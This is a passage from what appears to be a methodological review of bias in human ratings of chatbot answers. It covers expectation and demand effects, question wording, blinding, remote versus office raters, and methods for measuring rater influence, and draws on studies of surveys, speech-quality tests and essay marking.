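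In the second experiment, 75 people each solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but solved about 61% of the puzzles either way. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher with the AI. The webcam story may have worked better this time because each person could compare working with and without the AI. A rater who knows which of two chatbot answers comes from the "improved" model can make a similar comparison.

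People whose expectations rose most tended to do relatively better with the supposed AI (a correlation of 0.28). Perhaps confidence helped some of them, but the researchers didn't control how much each person's expectations rose, and average performance didn't change. For rating projects, this suggests that a flattering description of the system would distort a general helpfulness score more than a count of errors that raters have to look up.

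High expectations can also lower scores. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which players saw other people's ratings of a game before playing it. Players who saw good ratings scored the game higher if it lived up to them and lower if it disappointed. An organiser therefore can't correct for an enthusiastic briefing by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

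The effect also depends on whether raters score answers one at a time or compare them. Suppose a briefing praises "our chatbot" and raises every score by half a point. An average score of 5 would become 5.5. Raters choosing the better of two answers would make the same choices as before, as long as they believed that both came from the praised chatbot. If the briefing praised only one of two models, the full half point would count in that model's favour.

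Kosch and colleagues recommend testing a new system against a sham with the same description, much as a drug trial uses a sugar pill. A rating project could run a similar check by swapping the model descriptions for a random subset of raters. Suppose the new model is better by 0.2 points and the word "new" adds 0.5 to a model's rating. Raters with the correct descriptions would put the new model ahead by 0.7, while raters with swapped descriptions would put it behind by 0.3. The average of the two results is the true 0.2, if the word adds the same amount to either model.

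### Guessing what the organiser wants

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how participants try to work out what an experiment is for. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that let them guess what the experimenter hopes to find. They include rumours about the study, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. A rater who scores a chatbot, hears that engineers have updated it, and then scores it again can guess that the engineers hope for higher scores.

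Orne believed that most participants want to be "good subjects" who help the study succeed. As evidence, he describes giving people about 2,000 sheets of sums, each with 224 additions. They kept working for hours, and in one case the experimenter gave up after five and a half. People also continued for several hours when the written instructions on cards were to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. These informal trials, with three or four people per group, show that participants will follow strange instructions, but not that they will change an honest judgment to please someone.

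Orne also suspected that subtle cues influence people more than obvious ones. Someone who realises what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction. If he was right, a small "new" badge beside a chatbot answer could bias raters more than an open statement that the company hopes the new model will win.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how telling participants the hypothesis affected their responses. In five surveys with more than 12,000 people, they repeated five experiments from political science and related fields. In one experiment, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that emphasised free speech. The others concerned partisan news, the use of force against another country, welfare, and the names of job applicants.

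Some participants received no information about the purpose, while others received a hint or the full hypothesis. In one survey, the researchers told different groups opposite hypotheses, so that people who wanted to help would move in opposite directions. They calculated the demand effect as

(treatment − control, with information) − (treatment − control, without information)

For example, if the free-speech article raised support for the rally by 10 points among people who did not know the hypothesis and by 15 points among those who did, the demand effect would be 5 points.

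Mummolo and Peterson found that knowing a study's hypothesis had almost no effect on people's answers. In one news experiment, people who knew the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it, as Orne might have predicted, but this didn't happen in the next survey. They also offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus sometimes changed the results but had no detectable effect on average across the experiments.

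Many participants hadn't taken in the hypothesis. About a third of those told nothing about it picked the right one from a list, and stating it explicitly raised this share by only 10 to 22 points in the first two surveys. Mummolo and Peterson regard inattention as one reason demand effects may be weak. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes to a writer named Sood the stronger view that inattention explains the whole result. If so, the result is weak evidence about people who read their instructions carefully.

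### Would paid raters behave the same way?

Three of the surveys used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site where people need high approval ratings to qualify for many tasks. Mummolo and Peterson chose the site partly because these workers have a reason to please researchers. Telling the workers the hypothesis still didn't produce the expected results. This is some evidence that depending on an organiser's approval isn't enough to create a demand effect.

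A contractor who has rated chatbots for the same client for months has more to lose than someone who fills in a single survey. Raters may also pay closer attention because they often have to pass tests and justify their answers in writing. If so, inattention would protect a rating project less than it may have protected the surveys.

Raters can also more easily give the result the company wants, because a rater who sees two labelled answers knows which one the company would prefer. In most of the survey experiments, each person saw only one version of the material, so anyone trying to help the researchers would have had to guess how people with the other version would respond.

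The partisan news experiment is the closest match, since people chose between two headlines from named outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Telling them that the researchers expected them to favour outlets friendly to their own party didn't make them do so more often. But many people have firm opinions about these outlets, and a rater who can hardly tell two chatbot answers apart may be easier to sway.

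On the other hand, raters may not want to help, like the contractor who admitted to deliberately picking the worst output. Raters who do want to please their employer may also conclude that it wants honest scores, especially if it uses hidden test questions to catch careless raters. No one appears to have published an experiment on how paid raters' labels change when they are told which model the company hopes will win, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

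Knowing how the company will use the ratings can also change how people rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues, which found that people often change their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system. Some override their own judgment to teach it a norm. For example, a rater who enjoys a sarcastic reply might reject it because they don't think a chatbot should be sarcastic to everyone. This makes the label better if the company wants to learn how the rater wants chatbots to behave, but biased if it wants to learn which reply the rater enjoyed.

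### The wording of the question

The wording of a question can influence raters even when the briefing reveals nothing about the system or the study. For example, "How much better is the second answer?" assumes that the second answer is better. A more neutral question would be "Which answer is better, if either?" Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, argue that researchers who ask people to evaluate computer-generated text have largely overlooked such effects and often don't report the wording they used. Theirs is an opinion paper and doesn't include measurements of these effects. They recommend publishing the question wording and other relevant details, which would also make studies easier to compare.

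Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's preferences through the information on the screen, the training and the question they were asked. Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid, so the results apply to chatbot answers only by analogy. Everyone learned that the vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal and makes three moves. On Path A, it heads directly away from the goal and collects two coins, while on Path B, it heads straight towards the goal.

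| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the path | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Most points available afterwards | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Total | 41 | 45 |

Someone who counts only the points so far, a measure researchers call partial return, prefers A. Someone who judges how good the decisions were prefers B, because A loses 4 points compared with the best possible route, and this loss is A's regret.

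An algorithm that learns from preferences has to assume that people use a particular measure. A common formula for the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's advantage over B on the chosen measure. For partial return d is 2, which gives A an 88% chance. For regret d is −4, which gives it 2%. If a person chooses B because it is the better route, but the algorithm assumes partial return, the choice suggests that the person dislikes coins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to make people's choices fit the measure that the algorithm assumed.

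In the first study, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Participants' choices moved significantly towards the measure they were shown, although nobody had told them to use it. This was only a test of principle, because an organiser would normally need to know what people value before calculating either measure.

The second study taught people one of the two measures, using a worked example and practice with feedback. Each group had ten people. Their choices also moved towards the measure they had learned, but the researchers had also changed the question to suit that measure, so training may not have caused the whole shift. In a follow-up, people learned a measure in the vehicle game and then judged paths in a spaceship game. Training in partial return still affected their choices, but training in regret had no detectable effect.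 The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. There was also less room for change, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

In the third study, only the question differed between groups. Each group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards partial return. The question about decision-making had no statistically significant effect.

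A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers wanted one group to consider both the points so far and where the vehicle ended up, so they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Instead, the group's choices moved significantly towards regret, which also depends on whether entering a tunnel was a good decision. An organiser who changes a question should therefore test whether the change has the intended effect.

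The training and question studies had only nine or ten people per group. Their statistical tests treated each judgment as a separate observation, so one or two unusual people could have strongly influenced the results. The display study is stronger evidence because its groups were about four times as large.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. That is plausible in a game where the experimenters set the value of every coin. With chatbot answers, nobody knows a rater's underlying values in advance. Teaching raters to judge answers by their long-term usefulness might help them express a view they already hold, which would make the labels easier for the algorithm to interpret. But it might also give them a new view, which would bias the labels if the target is the rater's original preference.

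### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding means hiding information that could influence a judgment, most often the names of the models. It would have prevented the large shifts that Zhu and colleagues produced with their labels. But raters can still guess the source from the writing, and someone who has read thousands of answers from one chatbot may recognise phrases it often uses. Hiding the names also doesn't remove the influence of a briefing that praises the whole system.

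*Can Humans Detect AI?* suggests that people may guess a text's source from cues that are hard to identify. Tabach (2026) gave 21 people a chatbot to help them write opinion pieces and warned some of them that an AI detector would scan the result. Judges then saw one piece from each group and were asked which was "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although none of the measured features of the text differed between the groups. With only 41 pieces, a few distinctive ones could have produced this result.

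Showing the answers in random order stops a preference for the first or second position from favouring one model. It also keeps raters from identifying the new model by its position. But if the models' names are visible, they have the same effect on raters in either position. Shuffling spreads a rater's habit of favouring the first answer evenly across the models but doesn't reduce it, so some individual labels will still be wrong.

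Neutral wording removes hints about the preferred answer, but raters still have to decide what the question means. From the second grid study onwards, the control groups were asked "Which path do you prefer?", and their choices tended to follow regret even though they had not been trained in it. Using an algorithm that assumed partial return could have led to wrong inferences from those choices, despite the neutral question. The employer's standing rules would also still influence raters who had learned them.

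A cover story hides the purpose of a study behind a different or broader one. Tabach told the writers that the research was about how people use AI writing tools, which was true but left out the question about detection warnings. At the end he asked what they thought the study was about, and nobody guessed its full purpose. But Orne noted that participants may pretend to be naive because they don't want to spoil the study, and that experimenters may be glad not to press them. A cover story also leaves source labels and claims about quality in place.

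False cover stories seem especially unsuitable for people who rate for months. These raters can talk to each other, and once they discover a deception they may look for hidden purposes in every later task. Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that deceiving survey participants may often be unnecessary. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson similarly conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects in experiments and surveys generally. Researchers can also estimate how large these effects could be, as described later.

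For a rating project, a true but incomplete briefing is probably better. The organiser could tell raters that they will compare two systems and that the systems' mistakes matter as much as their strengths, without saying which system is new. Team leads and reviewers shouldn't know either. Mummolo and Peterson point out that online surveys remove the personal contact through which an experimenter can give away a hypothesis. Raters who share a chat channel with their lead have that contact, and a lead who knows which answers come from the new model could reveal them by querying every low score those answers receive.

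Sometimes the organiser shouldn't hide the source. Customers usually know they are talking to a chatbot, and if that makes them trust its advice less, the lower trust is part of their experience. A company that wants to predict customer satisfaction should show raters the label that customers will see. If it wants to know which of two answers is clearer, it should leave the label out.

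## Remote and in-person rating

A team lead can brief raters in an office, where they see how colleagues react, or send the same briefing to raters at home. Employers use both arrangements. Miceli and colleagues observed image labellers who worked on site at companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Raters for Aptis, an English test run by the British Council, train online for about 20 hours over eight days, pass an accreditation test and then mark speaking and writing from home.

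### What differs between home and office

"Remote" and "in-person" each stand for several conditions that an employer could change separately.

| Part of the setting | How it could change the rating of a chatbot answer |
|---|---|
| Who is recruited | People who live near an office may like a different tone from people elsewhere |
| A supervisor in the room | A rater may avoid a score that would be awkward to defend aloud |
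| Sight of co-workers | A rater may hurry because others have finished, or hear a neighbour laugh at an answer |
| Speed of answers to questions | A rater who has to wait an hour for a ruling may guess |
| Training | A trainer can notice a puzzled face, while a recorded lesson carries on |
| Equipment and distractions | A long answer may seem more tedious on a small screen in a noisy kitchen |
| Monitoring by software | A rater who knows that the software times each task may not stop to check a fact |

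Suppose office staff find 80% of the factual errors in a set of chatbot answers and crowd workers find 70%. Better training for the office staff could explain the whole 10-point difference, or training might have added 14 points while a supervisor who made the staff nervous took away 4. The comparison shows only the net difference, so the organiser can't tell which part of the setting to change.

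A total of zero would be just as hard to interpret, because large effects can cancel each other out. The parts can also depend on each other. For example, quick answers from a supervisor matter more when training was poor, so the same supervisor could help on one project and make no difference on another.

### Listening tests in laboratories and at home

Some of the most careful comparisons involve machine-processed speech. *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Cutler and Ristea, 2023) describes two standards from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. P.800 defines how to measure speech quality in a laboratory, and P.808 extends the method to crowd workers. In the basic test, people listen to a short clip and rate it from 1 to 5, and the average rating is called the mean opinion score.

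Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, had workers on Mechanical Turk rate 200 speech files that a laboratory had already tested. The files covered 50 conditions, each with a different kind of damage from the transmission channel. The laboratory had collected 96 ratings per condition, so Naderi and Cutler repeatedly drew 96 crowd ratings per condition at random and compared the averages. The correlation between the crowd and laboratory scores was 0.954, and between their rankings it was 0.923.

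The typical gap between the two scores for a condition was 0.24 points. Rescaling the crowd's scores to fit the laboratory scores reduced the gap only to 0.21, so most of it did not come from one group being harsher overall.

The listeners, rooms, equipment and supervision all differed between the two tests, but the averages were still much the same. This is good evidence that these differences together matter little for this task, though some of their effects may have cancelled each other out. High correlations are also easier to get when some clips are clear and others badly distorted, and when each average rests on 96 ratings. Projects that compare two good chatbot answers with three to five raters have neither the wide range in quality nor the large number of ratings.

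In a second test, Naderi and Cutler took 700 clips from a competition for neural networks that remove background noise, and had a new group of about 89 workers rate them on each of five days. The best of the four networks came first every day and the worst came last. The middle two were close in quality: each ranked higher on two days, and they tied on the other. So if a company had two similar chatbots rated once in an office and once remotely, their order could change even if the setting had no effect.

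Overall scores also shifted from day to day. Naderi and Cutler removed this shift by subtracting the score that each day's workers gave to the untreated noisy speech. This raised consistency across the five days from 0.72 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A chatbot project could make a similar correction by including the same few reference answers in both settings.

#### Software in place of a supervisor

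Crowd workers listen unsupervised, so Naderi and Cutler's software checks that they play every clip to the end and wear both earphones. It also asks them to compare four pairs of clips, which is hard to do in a noisy room. Workers who pass don't have to repeat this test for 30 minutes. The researchers also hide a trapping question among the real clips to catch workers who aren't paying attention, along with a clip whose quality they already know.

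Submissions that passed the room test gave much more consistent results across the five days than those that failed it (0.90 against 0.46, after subtracting the score for noisy speech). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the room, because an inattentive worker in a quiet room can also fail the test. Naderi and Cutler also warn that the groups that passed and failed were of different sizes, so the figures don't give the exact effect of each check.

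Only eight submissions in all five runs failed the trapping question. Naderi and Cutler still think such questions are useful, because earlier studies found that simply including them encouraged people to work more carefully.

Some of these checks would work badly for preference labels. The software excludes ratings that vary too little, which makes sense when the clips clearly differ in quality. But this rule would also exclude the ratings of someone who honestly finds most chatbot answers about equally good. Excluding people who misjudge a known item can also remove raters with minority tastes, as in the earlier example of OpenAI's screening test.

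Laboratory tests aren't always the better standard. Naderi and Cutler point out that they lack realism, since people usually listen in ordinary places on ordinary devices. A rater's noisy kitchen may be part of what a company should measure if it wants to know how a voice assistant sounds to its customers, but when the company wants to know which of two versions has less distortion, the noise makes the difference harder to hear.

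These results probably transfer best to quick judgments that need little explanation, such as rating the sound of a short clip. Someone who applies a long style guide to a chatbot answer might ask a supervisor several times a day what a rule means.

### Trained students and untrained crowd workers

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) found a much larger difference in a comparison that used language-model output. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, they asked people whether a person or a computer had written a passage. Half of the 300 passages came from web pages and half from GPT-2, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's. Raters saw the first few words, guessed, and guessed again each time the visible text doubled in length.

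Ippolito and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether passages were written by a person or a machine. The workers were correct about half the time, no better than chance, even on the longest passages. The researchers then repeated the study with university students, after walking them through ten examples as a group. With no further guidance, the students were correct more than 70% of the time. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), a later study of how to train people for this task, gives the figure as 71.4%.

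The crowd workers leaned towards "human", choosing it for more than 70% of the answers they said they were definite about, compared with 52% for the students. But the students probably did more than become suspicious, because half the passages were machine-written, and a rater who can't tell the difference is right about half the time however often they say "machine".

The 20-point gain may not be due to working in person, because the students differed from the crowd workers in other ways that could each have produced it. They differed in education and probably in their reasons for taking part. They had also seen ten examples together, so one student could have learned from another's question. The examples seem the most likely cause, because the task depends on knowing what kinds of mistakes GPT-2 made. An organiser could also show the same examples to people working at home.

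### Essay markers trained online and face to face

Exam boards have compared remote and in-person settings more directly, because they train many markers and bringing them together is expensive. Their results apply to chatbot ratings only by analogy, but the work is similar. Markers read a text, apply written criteria and enter a score, and their employer checks their scores against those agreed by experts.

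Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007), in *Re-training writing raters online*, retrained markers of a university's English test, some online and others face to face. Everyone marked 70 scripts before the training and again afterwards. Both kinds of training brought the markers closer together in severity, meaning how harshly they scored on average, and the online training may have worked slightly better. Both groups were already consistent before training, and afterwards the online group may have become slightly more consistent, while the face-to-face group varied slightly more. Later papers disagree about whether each group had eight markers or 16, but either number is too small to establish such slight differences.

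Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010) ran a larger comparison, reported in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face*. They divided 120 experienced markers into three groups of 40. One group trained online and marked at home, another had the same online training but worked at a scoring centre, and the third trained face to face at the centre. Everyone marked the same 400 school essays on a computer, using a four-point scale, and received the same pay. The face-to-face trainer used the written explanations from the online course so that the groups would learn the same things.

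| | Home, online training | Centre, online training | Centre, face-to-face training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with other markers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Exact agreement with the experts | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Hours of training | 3.4 | 4.75 | 12 |
| Hours of marking | 15.0 | 18.8 | 17.4 |

Severity doesn't affect the correlations, since a marker who takes a point off every essay still ranks them in the same order. Exact agreement depends on severity, and it was almost identical in the three groups. Face-to-face training took about three times as long as online training. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that introductions, individual questions and handing out paper took up time, and that the whole group had to wait for its slowest member.

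The first two columns come closest to isolating the effect of location, because both groups used the same online course. The home group did slightly better on both correlations. Wolfe and colleagues report no statistically significant differences in score quality, but their test of the correlations seems to have been too weak. Their reported results match a formula that treats each group's average as one correlation based on 40 observations, but each group had 40 markers, and each marker's correlation covered 400 essays. In a direct comparison of the markers, based on the published averages and standard deviations, the home group agreed with other markers more than the face-to-face group did, by about 2.7 standard errors, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

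This still doesn't show that working at home makes people better markers. Wolfe and colleagues matched the groups on background but did not assign people at random. The home group had a higher share of people with a graduate degree (45%, compared with 20% in the other two groups) and of people under 55. All 40 face-to-face markers also attended the same session, so one trainer's manner or one talkative participant could have influenced the whole group.

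The choice of essays may also have favoured the home group. The scoring directors left out blank, off-topic and very unusual essays because markers would normally send these to a supervisor, and quick access to a supervisor probably matters most for such cases. Supervisors' logs suggest that the three groups needed different kinds of help. Markers trained face to face seemed to ask more questions, and more of them about the writing itself, while those at home tended to ask about practical arrangements. The home markers may have understood the criteria just as well, or they may not have bothered to ask. Their scores make a serious misunderstanding unlikely, at least for ordinary essays.

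#### Larger and better-controlled comparisons

Chamberlain and Taylor (2011), in *Online or face-to-face*, randomly assigned 89 experienced examiners to online or face-to-face training. The examiners marked 30 history scripts before training and another 30 after. Both kinds of training improved their accuracy and consistency by comparable amounts. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about training than the matched groups provide, but the study doesn't show whether people mark differently at home.

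New markers may need more help than experienced ones. *Evaluating the relative effectiveness of online and face-to-face training* (Knoch, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2018) found no significant difference between new markers trained online and those trained face to face, either just after training or during their first five months of live marking. But an earlier study by Brown and Jacquith, as reported in *An evaluation of an online rater training program* (Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman, 2016), found that online-trained markers in a mixed group of new and experienced people were less consistent and more likely to be extremely lenient or harsh.

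The difference may depend on whether online trainees can talk to each other. Most of the online courses that Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman review had no discussion forum, and they think such courses risk losing what markers learn from comparing their reasoning. In the one study with a forum, the discussion produced "more honest opinions" but also wandered off the subject. Large face-to-face sessions can intimidate people, so a quiet marker might be more willing to admit to an unpopular score online than in a room. This would be a reason to train raters online if a chatbot project is meant to collect their own preferences.

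The best evidence about everyday work comes from *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022), a study of the marking of an American school test taken by about 1.7 million students. Of the 1,329 markers, some worked at scoring sites and others remotely. Unlike in some earlier studies, markers had the same level of support in both settings. The remote lessons were scripted videos made by the directors who taught on site. About one in 20 answers was a hidden check that experts had already scored, which gave Palermo 644,670 scores to compare with the experts' scores.

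Answers earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and markers' scores differed from the expert score by 0.15 points on average. After adjusting for the markers' experience, education and test results, and for the difficulty of the answers, Palermo estimated that on-site markers' errors were 0.008 points larger than remote markers' errors. The plausible range ran from 0.002 points smaller to 0.019 points larger. Even at the upper end, on-site markers would have made only one extra one-point error in about 50 answers. The study therefore rules out a large difference, which makes it much more informative than a small study that finds none.

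Markers on the evening shift were slightly less accurate than those on the day shift, by an estimated 0.012 points, so the choice of shift seems to have mattered about as little as location. Palermo suspects that evening markers were tired, or that their shorter shift gave them less uninterrupted practice.

Palermo didn't assign markers to a location at random, and people may have chosen the setting where they worked best. Palermo works for a scoring company, and Wolfe and colleagues worked for Pearson, which also scores tests. Both companies could save money if remote marking proved as good as on-site marking. Independent replications would help, although Palermo's result agrees with most of the others.

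The studies of marking all measure how well people apply someone else's standard. They support remote work for raters who follow the employer's guidance, provided that the employer trains and checks them as well as it does raters in an office. They don't show whether an office changes which chatbot answer a rater personally prefers, because the researchers scored any disagreement with the experts as an error.

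### When someone else learns the answer

Survey research asks questions that have no expert answer to copy and that people may not want to answer honestly. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates about their academic record, including things they might be embarrassed to admit. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form, and checked the answers against university records. People reported more sensitive information on the web than to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. The automated voice system fell between the two.

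The conditions differed in whether another person heard the answer, and the telephone interviewer was not in the room, so the experiment is better evidence about privacy than about location. A rater at home whose supervisor reads every label with the rater's name on it may have less privacy than an office worker whose labels are anonymous.

The finding seems most relevant when a rating could reveal something about the rater. For example, a rater who prefers a chatbot's frank answer to a question about sex might choose an evasive one if a manager could see the choice. The same could happen with jokes about religion or criticism of the rater's own employer. Raters probably have less reason to hide a preference that is unlikely to embarrass them, such as one for a shorter recipe.

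Two differences limit how far the survey result applies to raters. The graduates reported facts about themselves, while raters judge a text and can attribute the judgment to the guidelines, which should make the effect weaker for raters. The graduates also had no continuing relationship with the interviewer, whereas a rater's supervisor may decide whether the rater keeps the job, which could make the effect stronger.

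### Remote raters talk to each other

Remote raters don't necessarily work independently, even though they can't see each other. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray and colleagues (2016) combined interviews, fieldwork in India and the United States, surveys and data from four crowd-work platforms, including Mechanical Turk and a Microsoft platform for tasks such as judging search results. They found that crowd workers helped each other deal with paperwork, find well-paid tasks and reliable employers, and replace the social contact of an ordinary workplace. The platforms didn't support this, so workers used their own channels.

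The contractors' Slack channels mentioned earlier show that people who rate model outputs communicate too. Advice such as "this client rejects anything with a joke in it" could reach hundreds of raters in different cities and shift all their scores in the same direction. A manager in an office might overhear such advice and correct it, but the organiser of a rating project may never learn of it if raters share it in a private chat group.

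Gray and colleagues studied how workers cooperate, and their findings don't show that workers copied each other's answers. Much of the communication they describe, such as help with registration or a warning about a client who doesn't pay, has nothing to do with scores. Some of it probably improves the ratings, because a confused worker gets an explanation that the employer failed to give. Banning communication between workers would be unfair to people who have no other support, and would probably make it harder to observe.

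A better remedy might be an official channel where organisers answer questions quickly and share each ruling with all raters. In a survey of raters' own tastes, the channel should handle only practical questions, and organisers could ask raters afterwards whether they had discussed any items elsewhere.

### How to test location alone

None of the comparisons above randomly assigned people to rate language-model outputs at home or in an office with everything else equal. An experiment that did so could start with 60 people willing to work in either place. All would take the same online training, use identical laptops and read the same guidance. They would send questions to the same person through the same chat window, with the same delay before each answer.

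The researchers would randomly assign 30 people to work in the office for the first week and at home for the second. The other 30 would do the reverse. Everyone would rate the same two sets of chatbot answers, and half of each group would start with each set, so that neither location always got the easier one. Subtracting each person's average score at home from their average in the office would estimate the effect of location without mixing in differences between people.

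If these individual differences had a standard deviation of 0.4 on a seven-point scale, the standard error of their average would be

0.4 ÷ √60 ≈ 0.05

and the experiment would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.15 points. The researchers should also compare the two groups in the first week alone, because habits that people pick up in the office might follow them home.

Average scores could stay the same while raters scored more alike or became less willing to use extreme scores, so the researchers would also need to compare the spread of scores. They should include some factual questions with known answers, to see whether accuracy changes, and some sensitive items, where an office might make people more cautious.

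This version would show only whether location matters. To find out why, the researchers could vary one feature of the setting at a time within each location. For instance, a supervisor could be in the room for half the office sessions and watch the screen remotely for half the home sessions. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, took this approach to essay marking, randomly assigning 66 raters to train at their own pace or together. The researchers should also spread the office workers over several rooms. If they all sat together, one outspoken rater could influence everyone, and the researchers might mistake that rater's effect for the effect of the office.

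Random assignment removes differences in recruitment, which helps explain a change in scores but is less useful for planning a project. Wolfe and colleagues point out that people who live near a scoring centre may differ from those who apply for remote work. A company choosing between opening an office and hiring across the country also needs to know how the people it would recruit in each case rate the same answers.

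## Detecting and measuring the influence

Inter-rater agreement can be highest where the ratings are furthest from the target, because raters who share an influence, such as a team lead, a chat channel or an office, agree with each other more. An organiser who suspects such an influence will probably check agreement first, since most projects already calculate it.

### Why high agreement can't clear a dataset

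Suppose three raters work independently, while three others have learned from their team lead to give polite answers lower scores. Both groups score four chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and the scores are meant to measure how useful each answer is to users.

| Chatbot answer | Target | Independent raters | Average | Team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brisk | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
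| B, polite | 5 | 6, 4, 5 | 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| C, brisk | 3 | 3, 4, 2 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| D, polite | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |

The independent raters all give different scores to each answer, but their averages match the target. The team's members always agree, but they score both polite answers 2 points too low and prefer A to D, although D is more useful. The team would still score higher on a measure that corrects for chance, such as Fleiss' kappa, because the correction discounts only the agreement that random scoring would produce.

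*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, compared their scores with those of nine people for 300 generated responses. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967 and never fell below 0.939. The study also reports an agreement of 0.996, but this describes the average of all nine raters and follows almost directly from the first figure:

9 × 0.967 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.967) = 0.996

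The study concludes that differences among the raters probably don't explain why the AI judges disagreed with them. That is fair, but the figures would look the same if all nine raters had learned the same mistaken rule.

### Showing some raters and not others

The clearest test is to have everyone rate the same answers, but show colleagues' scores only to a randomly chosen group of raters. High displayed scores pull ratings up and low ones pull them down, so the overall average may not change. The organiser should therefore analyse the effects of high and low scores separately.

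| Displayed score | Average of raters who saw it | Average of raters who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In this invented example, the raters moved 0.4 of the way towards the displayed score in both cases, although the overall averages are identical.

An organiser can test guidance in the same way, by giving a random half of the raters a version without the rule against flattery. A rater who has read the rule can't forget it for the next answer, so each person has to stay with one version. If raters share a chat channel, the organiser should assign whole teams to one version or the other, because otherwise the rule may reach raters in the other group and make its effect look too small. Assigning teams makes the test less precise, because with 200 raters in ten teams, the organiser has only ten teams to compare.

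#### Weight on advice

Random exposure gives an average effect for a group. To see how far one person moves, the tool can record a private score, show the colleagues' score and then ask for a final one. Psychologists who study how people use advice calculate

weight on advice = (final score − initial score) ÷ (shown score − initial score)

If a rater starts at 3, sees a 6 and finishes at 4, the weight is (4 − 3) ÷ (6 − 3), or one third. This is w from the averaging model described earlier, except that it can be negative if the rater moves away from the shown score.

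The measure works badly when a rater's first score is close to the score they are shown. On a whole-number scale, a rater who starts at 5, sees a 6 and stays within that range can finish only at 5 or 6, so the weight must be 0 or 1. Such cases can dominate an average. Suppose three raters all see a 6. One moves from 3 to 4, one moves from 5 to 6, and one stays at 2. Their weights are 0.33, 1 and 0, which average 0.44. Dividing their total movement of 2 points by their total gap of 8 gives 0.25, because the rater who started at 5 counts for less.

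Raters may also change a score just because they have read the answer again. Someone who enters 3 by mistake, is shown a 6 and then corrects the 3 to 4 will seem to have given the 6 a weight of one third. Some raters should therefore rescore the answer without seeing anyone else's score, so that the organiser can subtract the changes people make anyway. This method may also underestimate influence, because people may defend a score they have already given and follow their colleagues less closely than if they had seen the colleagues' scores first.

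To get some idea of why raters changed their scores, an organiser could tell a random half of them that their reviewer will see the final score, and truthfully tell the rest that nobody will connect it with their name. If only the first group change their scores, they are probably trying to avoid trouble with the reviewer and haven't learned anything about the answer.

#### Hidden repeats

A rating tool can show someone the same chatbot answer before and after a calibration session, without telling them it is a repeat. A change in score may show the session's effect, but people often judge the same thing differently anyway. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, cite a study in which people judged documents for relevance to a search and gave a different label 15 to 24% of the time when a near-identical copy came up later.

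The organiser therefore needs a second group who label the repeated items after the same interval but don't attend the session. If this group changes 20% of its labels and those who attended change 35%, the session probably accounts for the difference. If nearly all of the attendees' changes match the team lead's opinion, this suggests that the lead persuaded them, though they may have had good reasons to agree.

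Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just give the score they remember. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one rater's consistency. On a $5,000 project, repeating 5% of the items would cost another $250.

### Asking openly for high or low scores

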